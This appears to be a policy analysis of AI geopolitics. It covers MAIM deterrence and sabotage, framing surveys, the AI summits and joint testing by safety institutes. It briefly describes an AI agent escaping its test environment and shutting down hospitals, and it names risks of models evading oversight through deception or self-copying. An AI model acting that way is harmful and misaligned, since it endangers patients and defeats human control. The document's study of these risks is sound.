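Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies on states observing each other's progress, and that doing so is harder than its proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They also think spies have a good chance of observing rivals' progress, because security at most AI laboratories is lax.

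MIRI sees a circular argument here. Supporters of MAIM want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should begin with ordinary spying and move on to inspections later, but states would then have their worst information in the first and most dangerous years.

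Large data centres are easier to find than to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that they are exposed, because the hardware costs billions of dollars and the buildings are too large and hot to move underground easily. Mazarr replies that either country would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, which he thinks neither could do without nuclear weapons. Developers can also restart from a saved copy of a model if its training is attacked. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the two countries sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample was small.

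Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI down without stopping it. In the worked example, a successful attack averted the whole loss of 100. If the rival could rebuild and still had a 50% chance of reaching the same result, the attack would avert only 50. A would then attack only if it thought the project had at least a 67% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can build a more reliable system.

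Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, so that sabotage remains possible. Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might build data centres far from towns and military bases, and might even choose not to give them the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in and would not need missiles to intervene. Weaker security would be a serious risk, because spies and criminals could use the same weaknesses to steal a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, as Hatz notes, and weak security would make that harder.

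Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, a situation the two researchers consider dangerously unstable.

Other writers want to use deterrence to protect AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals an American model or attacks American AI infrastructure. Hatz describes an earlier suggestion by Baum and colleagues (2022) that threats to retaliate for such attacks could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. These policies conflict with MAIM. If Washington convinced Beijing that sabotage would bring severe retaliation, Beijing's threat to sabotage an American project would lose much of its force.

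### Striking first

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it asks each side to stand ready to attack first. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which governments would watch each other's laboratories with near paranoia. A state that expected an attack might also speed up its AI development, since a superintelligence finished in time could block the attack.

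Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think it is unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney had objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that states might not be able to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because a developer will fear sabotage even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They also argue that states would be tempted to attack under any policy, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make the temptation less dangerous.

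Their reply is strongest if governments come to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mazarr found little sign of this. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. If neither government is thinking of a preventive attack, a public doctrine of sabotage could lead them to consider one.

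A state can be tempted to attack early, while the danger is still uncertain, if waiting would make an attack less likely to work. If State A learns that its rival will move the project to a better protected site next year, where an attack would have only a 20% chance of working, then an attack will almost never be worthwhile after the move. A must either attack now, with less information, or give up the option. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided much of this pressure because each could wait and still be able to retaliate.

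### Escalation between nuclear powers

MAIM is meant to deter by denial, which strategists often consider less likely to escalate than punishment. MIRI doubts it could stay that way. If sabotage only delays a project, and the prize is world dominance, a determined government will accept the delay. The other side would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment between nuclear powers.

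*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that if sabotage is secret, a state could enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both governments might then believe they had a good chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that escalating in small steps lets the two sides understand each other before either does anything drastic. They also contend that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Governments do not currently take that view, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

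Delaney tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work, taking China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as described.

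These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and the steps affect each other. As Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But the calculation shows that a policy that needs many things to go right can fail three times out of four, even if each step looks plausible.

### Harm that nobody chose

A threat can deter only someone making a decision, so MAIM could have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach. At most, the fear of sabotage might have pushed the American government to supervise its developers more closely. Terrorists are also hard to deter, because they may have no data centres to lose and may welcome retaliation.

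To deal with terrorists, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang supplement MAIM with controls on advanced chips and on the spread of dangerous AI. Deterrence could prevent some accidents by discouraging the most reckless projects, but it offers little protection against mistakes made with ordinary AI systems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks such mistakes may become persistent as AI agents spread through economies.

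Several RAND researchers therefore put more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict AI. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a large programme to protect essential services. Unlike a threat, such protection also helps against accidents. It is a form of deterrence by denial as well, since an attack on a well-defended hospital network achieves less.

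But Mazarr also wants to disperse and harden AI infrastructure. A supporter of MAIM could reply that a state whose AI projects nobody can sabotage is more frightening, especially to a rival that does not believe its promises.

### Do threats replace agreements?

A simple form of MAIM needs no treaty, because states can spy and threaten on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement, and they see deterrence as a route to agreements. Rivals who distrust each other would be unlikely to accept a halt in development unless they could detect and stop cheating, and the fear of sabotage might persuade them to allow inspections. Delaney likewise thinks that whether MAIM could last for years depends on verification. Without it, each side would have reason to try a secret breakout before the other did.

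MIRI would move the threshold much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can observe these more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But such an early threshold would also prevent much ordinary AI development, so states would probably need to negotiate which uses remained lawful.

A threat also has to come with a promise not to attack if the rival stops, because a rival that expects an attack either way has no reason to stop. The rival must also believe that the other side won't race ahead once it has stopped. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would also be willing to limit its own, and that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI without doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could reassure others that it would not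 use powerful AI against them. The options include diplomacy, rules on which officials may use the systems, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour. But as Delaney notes, a state with overwhelming power could later abandon its promises.

If the two governments are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, inspections might be enough. Preparing to sabotage the other's data centres could destroy that trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need a penalty for cheating, but it need not be an attack. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024), in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol likewise restricts trade with states that refuse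 to join. Cutting off supplies could still provoke a rival, but it is easier to reverse than a strike on a data centre.

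## How do the three frames compare, and does the choice change anything?

Suppose a company in State A is testing an AI agent that looks for flaws in hospital software. The agent escapes its test environment, exploits a flaw in a live system and shuts down a network of twelve hospitals in State B. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances drive to other towns. Nobody in A ordered this, but officials in B know only that their hospitals are offline and that the attack came from computers in A.

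### One accident, three responses

If A accepted a duty of stewardship, it would hold itself responsible for supervising the company. As soon as A's officials learned of the accident, they would call a named office in B and explain when the agent got in, which flaw it used, and how to shut it out. They would also warn other countries whose hospitals use the same software. B would disconnect the affected machines, restore its records from backups, and later ask A for an explanation and perhaps for money.

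This only works if A knows what happened. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would each have to make their own companies report serious incidents before they could warn each other. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, since an official in A might decide that one affecting twelve hospitals wasn't serious enough. A detailed warning could also reach criminals before other hospitals had fixed the flaw.

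If both governments saw AI as a race, A would consider the outage B's problem, since B failed to protect its own hospitals. A would tell B just enough to end the outage, or nothing at all, because a rival could learn from the company's records what the agent could do. B would ban A's agents from its hospitals and pay its own companies to build replacements. Losing that market would give A's companies a reason to be more careful. But they would also learn to keep quiet about accidents, B's developers would hurry, and the flaw would remain unfixed in every other country that used the software.

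If the two governments relied on deterrence, B would first ask whether A had attacked it. B would hold A's government responsible, either for ordering the attack or for tolerating a dangerous project. A would deny giving the order and warn B not to retaliate. B might still attack the company's data centre, which A would see as unprovoked because it knew it had attacked nobody. But if B did nothing, another state might later disguise a real attack as an accident.

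B's choice would depend on how likely it thought a deliberate attack was. Suppose B would gain 50 units by retaliating against a deliberate attack, because this would discourage further attacks, and lose 40 by retaliating if the outage was an accident. B should then retaliate if it puts the chance of a deliberate attack above about 44%. Its initial estimate is 30%. B also believes that a government would send a prompt warning 80% of the time if its company had caused an accident, but only 20% of the time if it had attacked. If A warns B promptly, B's estimate falls to about 10%. If B hears nothing, its estimate rises to about 63% and it retaliates. If A stayed silent to protect its lead, it could therefore start a conflict that neither side wanted.

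| | Stewardship | Competition | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible** | A, for supervising the company | B, for its own defences | A's government, as the suspected attacker |
| **What A tells B** | Whatever helps to end the outage | As little as possible | That it did not attack and would answer retaliation |
| **What B does next** | Repairs its systems and asks for an explanation | Bans A's agents and builds its own | Goes on alert and may retaliate |
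| **What can go wrong** | A learns too late, or shares the flaw too widely | The flaw stays open elsewhere | B punishes an accident |
| **Place of small states** | Entitled to warnings and help | Customers of one side or the other | Bystanders, or hosts of targets |
| **Risk handled worst** | Deliberate cheating by a powerful state | Loss of control at a country's own leading developer | Accidents, and attacks by criminals or terrorists |

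If B were a small country, A, as a steward, would still owe it a warning, and probably more help with repairs. In a race, B could threaten to buy its software elsewhere, but losing such a small market might barely affect A's companies. Deterrence would offer B almost nothing, because B could not plausibly threaten A. B might still suffer in other countries' conflicts, as the United Arab Emirates did when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres there.

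### Do frames shift opinion?

There is some evidence that how people hear about AI changes what they want governments to do, but the effects are uneven. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported an early experiment on the arms race, carried out in 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* from GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford, describes the experiment.

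All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article about the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
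- A common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

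Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, and only on support for military investment. It reduced agreement with that policy by 27%, according to the chapter, but GovAI's *Executive summary* of the same report calls the decrease slight, so the effect is probably smaller than the figure suggests. None of the articles noticeably increased support for cooperation. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military investment.

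The experiment is a weak test of the competition frame, because even people who read no article had just been told about an arms race. It does not isolate stewardship well either, because the articles quoting Musk and Hawking gave the same warning, and the difference in their effects could come from the speaker as much as from the appeal to humanity. Nobody read a message about deterrence. The survey also took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

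More recently, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This is good evidence that framing can affect views on AI policy, though on a different subject. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study in which participants read a scenario about conflict between nations. Afterward, they put the chance of a firm US-China pause in AI development at 19%, up from 13%. The study had only 42 participants, and they were predicting cooperation rather than saying whether they supported it.

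Opinions can change much more when people hear about a rival's actions. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall reported that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to imagine that other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. The sample was 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

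The Gallup questions differed in their hypothetical facts as well as their framing, and there is no sign that Gallup assigned them at random. Still, at least 14% of respondents seem to have wanted restraint only if other countries showed it too, as a player in a stag hunt would.

Other polls show that people often accept competition and cooperation together. Researchers at RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 and drew two quite different lessons from the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of AI as a race.

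A few months later, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, emphasised that 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to run such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose somebody picked a multinational or public-private partnership. People who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the American government or private firms, though the survey can't show whether the worry caused the preference.

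In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the public seems less committed to winning. Only 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead; the share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. The difference from RAND's result may be due more to the answer scales than to a change in opinion. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. This matters because a country that overestimates a rival can speed up its own efforts, as the United States did when it overestimated Soviet missile strength.

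Voters don't necessarily stop supporting AI safety measures when reminded of China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 Change Research poll preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, Change Research had found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, describes people who were open to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still favoured regulation.

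Outside the United States, researchers have mostly tested policies rather than frames. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies with randomly varied features. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. They chose international rules only about 3 points more often than national ones. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare.

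People who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety. A frame that made the danger more vivid might therefore increase support for safety rules, but the study did not test this.

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports results that look more favourable to cooperation. In a 2024 survey of 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, respondents preferred agreements led by the United Nations and joined by many states. But they were choosing between international agreements and could not opt for national rules instead.

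Distrust may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than a lack of support for it in principle. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and the rival government least. People who favoured international cooperation trusted the rival more, and Li suggests that talking about shared benefits could help close the gap in trust. That is possible, but it may also be that people who already trust foreigners find such talk more appealing.

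### Do frames shift policy, or follow it?

It is much harder to show that frames change what governments do. Officials may adopt a policy because they see AI as a race, or they may choose the policy first and talk about a race to win support for it.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* to measure how common race language was in the press. Their 2020 paper, *Mainframes*, found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the idea to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

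Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, widened the search to 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They counted four frames:

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A world without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

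Competition was the most common of the four frames the researchers looked for, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them. The researchers probably missed many cases, because they relied on finding phrases such as "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They also counted competition between companies. More than a fifth of the competition cases came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The researchers did not look for stewardship or deterrence. A count of articles also cannot show whether reading one changed any official's decisions.

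Analyses of national strategies have the same difficulty. *The real AI gap between China and the West*, an opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese leaders use a story of national rejuvenation to justify central direction of AI, while Western governments use talk of risk to justify constraints. But by the piece's own account, the Chinese state already had the powers that this story justifies. The description of the West also fits poorly with the White House's 2025 AI plan, which is about winning a race.

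The best evidence that frames influence policy comes from law. LawAI's *AI is Like…* surveys cases where the choice of analogy affected internet policy and, more recently, AI law. Courts and regulators often have to decide which existing thing a new technology resembles, and that decision determines which rules apply. Governments dealing with each other are under less pressure to choose and can describe AI differently to different audiences.

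The competition frame is popular in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman asked for regulation that would not slow his industry down. The paper concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation.

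In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, the race frame helps policies pass. But her remark also suggests that people attach it to policies they already wanted, and Transformer reports that some people who promote the race story want government contracts or looser regulation.

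*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with President Biden's senior officials. Although the officials talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, the journalists recalled that in private the officials judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that a government's public frame can be a poor guide to its reasons. Biden and Trump also spoke very differently about AI safety, yet both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, so that goal seems not to have depended on the public frame.

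Public opinion does not seem to have been decisive either. Lundgren and Tallberg judged that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, was the least consistent with what the public wanted, even in the United States. So a frame might change voters' minds without changing policy.

Simulation games come closer to showing how people in power might behave. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep these choices secret. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all the teams can also lose together. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

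The companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Governments tended to negotiate late and in a hurry, and players often broke their agreements. Many races ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI, so the possibility of attack had evidently not deterred the winner. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification, but even then a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

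However, the rules put the players in something like a race every time, so there are no games without a race to compare these with. The three people who ran the games also helped design them, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games, and many of the players already worked on AI or its risks. The games illustrate how a race could go wrong, but we can't learn from them whether calling it a race made it worse.

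The evidence best supports a modest version of the claim that frames shift opinion. The other two claims, that frames shift policy and that frames follow policy, rest mainly on testimony, and both could be true. An official might invoke China to win support for a programme, and a later government might then find the programme hard to cancel because voters have come to believe there is a race with China. To tell the claims apart, researchers would need dated internal records showing whether officials changed their reasoning before or after they changed their policy.

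### Can a government use all three frames?

Governments already combine them. As VOA described it, Washington and Beijing are racing to dominate AI while also trying to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. (A later section covers their talks, along with a speech that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave in November 2026.)

A government can combine the three frames coherently if it applies each to a different kind of situation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided AI incidents into deliberate attacks and accidents during research. A state could warn its rival about accidents, threaten to retaliate for attacks, and compete for customers the rest of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same when they agreed on rules for their ships but kept building missiles.

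The frames conflict when they call for opposite actions. In the hospital case, B needs to know about the flaw and the agent's behaviour, information a competitor would rather hide. The two governments could reduce this conflict by agreeing beforehand what a warning must contain. B has to know which systems the agent reached and how to stop it, but not how the company trained it. Triolo thought the US-China channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

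Competition also makes some kinds of stewardship harder than others. Reporting an accident hardly slows a company down, but the months of testing that might have prevented the accident could make the company lose its lead. A government that wants to win the race will therefore find it easier to promise to warn others about accidents than to promise to prevent them.

Secret sabotage is the hardest policy to combine with warnings. In the earlier example, a prompt warning reassured B because B believed that attackers rarely send one. If A had a policy of secretly sabotaging B's AI projects, then whenever B discovered an attack, A's agents would have good reason to call it an accident and send a helpful message about it. Once B thought attackers were as likely to send warnings as innocent governments, a warning from A would leave B's estimate at 30%. A government that wants others to believe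 its warnings would have to stop disguising attacks as accidents and convince others that it had stopped.

Officials would also have to choose a frame within hours, while the facts were still unclear. The two states could agree that B would treat an outage as an accident for, say, two days, as long as A kept handing over the company's records. That delay might be tolerable for a hospital network with backups, but it would be far too long if the agent had entered the systems that control nuclear weapons. This is why Sisson wants news of such an incident to reach both countries' leaders quickly.

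## What have the AI summits committed states to?

At four summits between 2023 and 2026, governments agreed to study the dangers of advanced AI together, compare their safety tests and keep meeting. No state promised to halt an AI project or let others inspect one. The most demanding promise came from sixteen companies, which agreed in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits set in advance.

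### Principles before the summits

Researchers wrote about shared AI risks before governments did. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they drew up 23 principles. They called for developers to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety, and for planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to the expected harm. The group saw the problem as a race that could end in disaster, but its members spoke only for themselves.

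Governments began with the milder problem of making AI trustworthy. In May 2019, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, and six other countries agreed that AI should respect human rights, that people should be able to understand and challenge its results, and that its makers should be accountable for how it works. Safety was one of several other principles. A month later the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. China is not an OECD member, but through the G20 it has shared a very general text on AI with the United States since 2019.

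The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union founded in June 2020, worked on putting such principles into practice. American officials had hesitated to join, and when they did, they presented it partly as a way to counter China. In November 2021, the 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States had left UNESCO by then. The members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this wording despite its extensive surveillance of its own people, which suggests how little a recommendation can constrain a government.

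The Hiroshima process, run by the G7 group of rich democracies, was the closest forerunner of the later summits. It is named after the Japanese city where G7 leaders met in May 2023. On 30 October, they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI. Developers who follow it check for dangers such as models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, or that copy themselves.

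### Bletchley names the danger

Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Britain had called the meeting to find next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The two main rivals, the United States and China, were among the signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration fits the stewardship frame. It states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", that many AI risks are international by nature, and that countries can best deal with them together.

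The promises were much smaller than the danger, and a state could have kept them all by sending people to meetings and paying for some research. The signatories resolved to work together for safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. Each would develop its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They said companies at the frontier had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

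On the second day, a smaller group met without China. Ten countries and the European Union, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed that it was important to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. The same ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration in Seoul and supplied most of the members of the later network of safety institutes.

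Britain also announced two projects that continued after the meeting. A minister said in a statement published by the UK Parliament that the country had set up the world's first AI safety institute and that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

### Seoul plans for thresholds

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in May 2024. Its title no longer included "Safety". *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, reported that many panellists at a parallel event welcomed the change because it left room to discuss harms people were already suffering. Yet the Seoul summit was where governments wrote their most specific account of frontier risk.

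The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration and an annex on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement. The list of ministerial signatories omits China, Brazil and Ireland, which had attended the Bletchley summit, and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

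The ministers described two severe risks. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. A model might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits part of the second description.

The ministers wanted thresholds for such risks, meaning levels of danger at which a model would be too risky without further protection. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop these together. The ministers' own wording was weaker, since they only "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration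 contains any thresholds.

### Paris splits the signatories

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote his country as a place to build AI and announced €109 billion in planned investment. According to Business Standard, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed a joint statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which called for urgent action on inequality and for help to build developing countries' capacity. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) put the statement forward for approval as a non-binding instrument.

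The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. The American government objected to the whole direction of the talks. Its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government instead complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied.

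China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not, the reverse of what happened in Seoul. The Paris text, on access and inclusion, fit China's own idea of stewardship better than the Seoul text on thresholds for frontier models, most of which American companies were building.

### New Delhi brings everybody back

The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many participants hoped it would help middle powers shape AI and spread its benefits beyond a few American and Chinese companies. The declaration came out a day late, endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. Three more countries joined afterwards. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list of 89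 endorsers in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

The declaration covers seven subjects, including access to AI resources, skills, science and energy use. Under most of them, the endorsers "take note of" something that others had prepared, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers. In diplomacy, taking note of a document acknowledges it without agreeing to follow it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "safety" or "risk". Its passage on secure and trusted AI says only that understanding the "potential security aspects" remains important.

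The United States signed this text after refusing to sign in Paris, probably because it stresses national sovereignty, praises industry's voluntary measures and makes no demands on American companies. Fortune described the week as producing a lot of investment but few binding commitments.

### Did the substance change with the vocabulary?

| Summit | Who agreed | What the text was mainly about | Strongest promise by states |
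|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Catastrophic and other risks from frontier AI | To intensify cooperation on understanding those risks |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Severe risks, with innovation and inclusion | A plan to work on risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the United States and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | To keep cooperating, mainly on access and social effects |
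| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Sharing the benefits of AI | To keep cooperating on voluntary schemes |

The substance of the summits changed, but not at the same time as their titles. Governments dropped the word "safety" from the title before Seoul, then went further on safety there than they had at Bletchley. The main change came between Seoul and Paris, when Donald Trump returned to the White House and France, as host, chose an agenda of investment and public benefit. The new title reflected these changes more than it caused them.

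The later texts also have a different purpose, which is to widen access to AI. An Indian or Kenyan minister can reasonably put affordable computing power and AI that works in local languages first, and governments had also promised at Bletchley to help developing countries. But access and safety are separate tasks, and progress on one does not make up for a lack of progress on the other.

Between 2023 and 2026, the summits lost a description of the danger from AI that had been signed by both the United States and China, along with the unfinished work on thresholds. They did not give up any limits on AI, because governments had never agreed on any.

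### The network of safety institutes

The practical results came mostly from officials and scientists who kept working between the summits. In the Seoul annex, the ten countries and the European Union stated a "shared ambition" to build a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

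Test results are hard to compare across countries. If a British and a Japanese institute test the same model and report different scores, a government needs to know whether the difference comes from the model's behaviour in each language or from how each institute asked the questions. The network ran three joint exercises to investigate such differences.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first round of tests, on one of Meta's Llama models, before the San Francisco meeting. The tests covered the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts instead of relying on a text it was given. Small differences in method could change the scores, and so could the techniques operators use to cut the cost of running a large model.

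The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two models with public weights. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and ways to get around safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge did not always agree with the humans. An institute that tests only in English, or relies only on an AI judge, can therefore miss failures.

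In the third exercise, later that year, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The institutes were again mainly interested in testing methods. An agent that fails to break into a test system may have refused, lacked the skill or run into a broken tool, and each means something different for safety. Testers can't tell which happened from a pass-or-fail result alone, so they need to read the record of what the agent did.

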